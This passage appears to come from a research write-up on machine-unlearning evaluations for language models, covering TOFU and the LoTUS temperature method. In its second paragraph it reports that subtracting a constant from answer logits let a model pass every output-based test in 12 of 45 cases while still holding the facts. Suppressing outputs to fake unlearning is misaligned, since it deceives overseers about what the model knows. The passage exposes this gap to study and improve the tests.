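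The problem could affect other targets that avoid retraining. *LoTUS* (2025), a method for classification models, adjusts a temperature during unlearning until accuracy on the forget set matches the original model's accuracy on data it has never seen. This works if the unseen examples are as hard for the original model as the forgotten ones would be for a reference model trained without them. For TOFU's invented authors, the right unseen questions would be about other invented authors in the same style, not general questions about strangers.

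A developer could also pass these tests without removing any knowledge from the model. Yang and Yeung took the model that had learned all the facts and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of the 45 cases, this brought the loss on those answers close enough to the reference's to pass every output-based test. Fine-tuning would have exposed this, because the model recovers the facts immediately.
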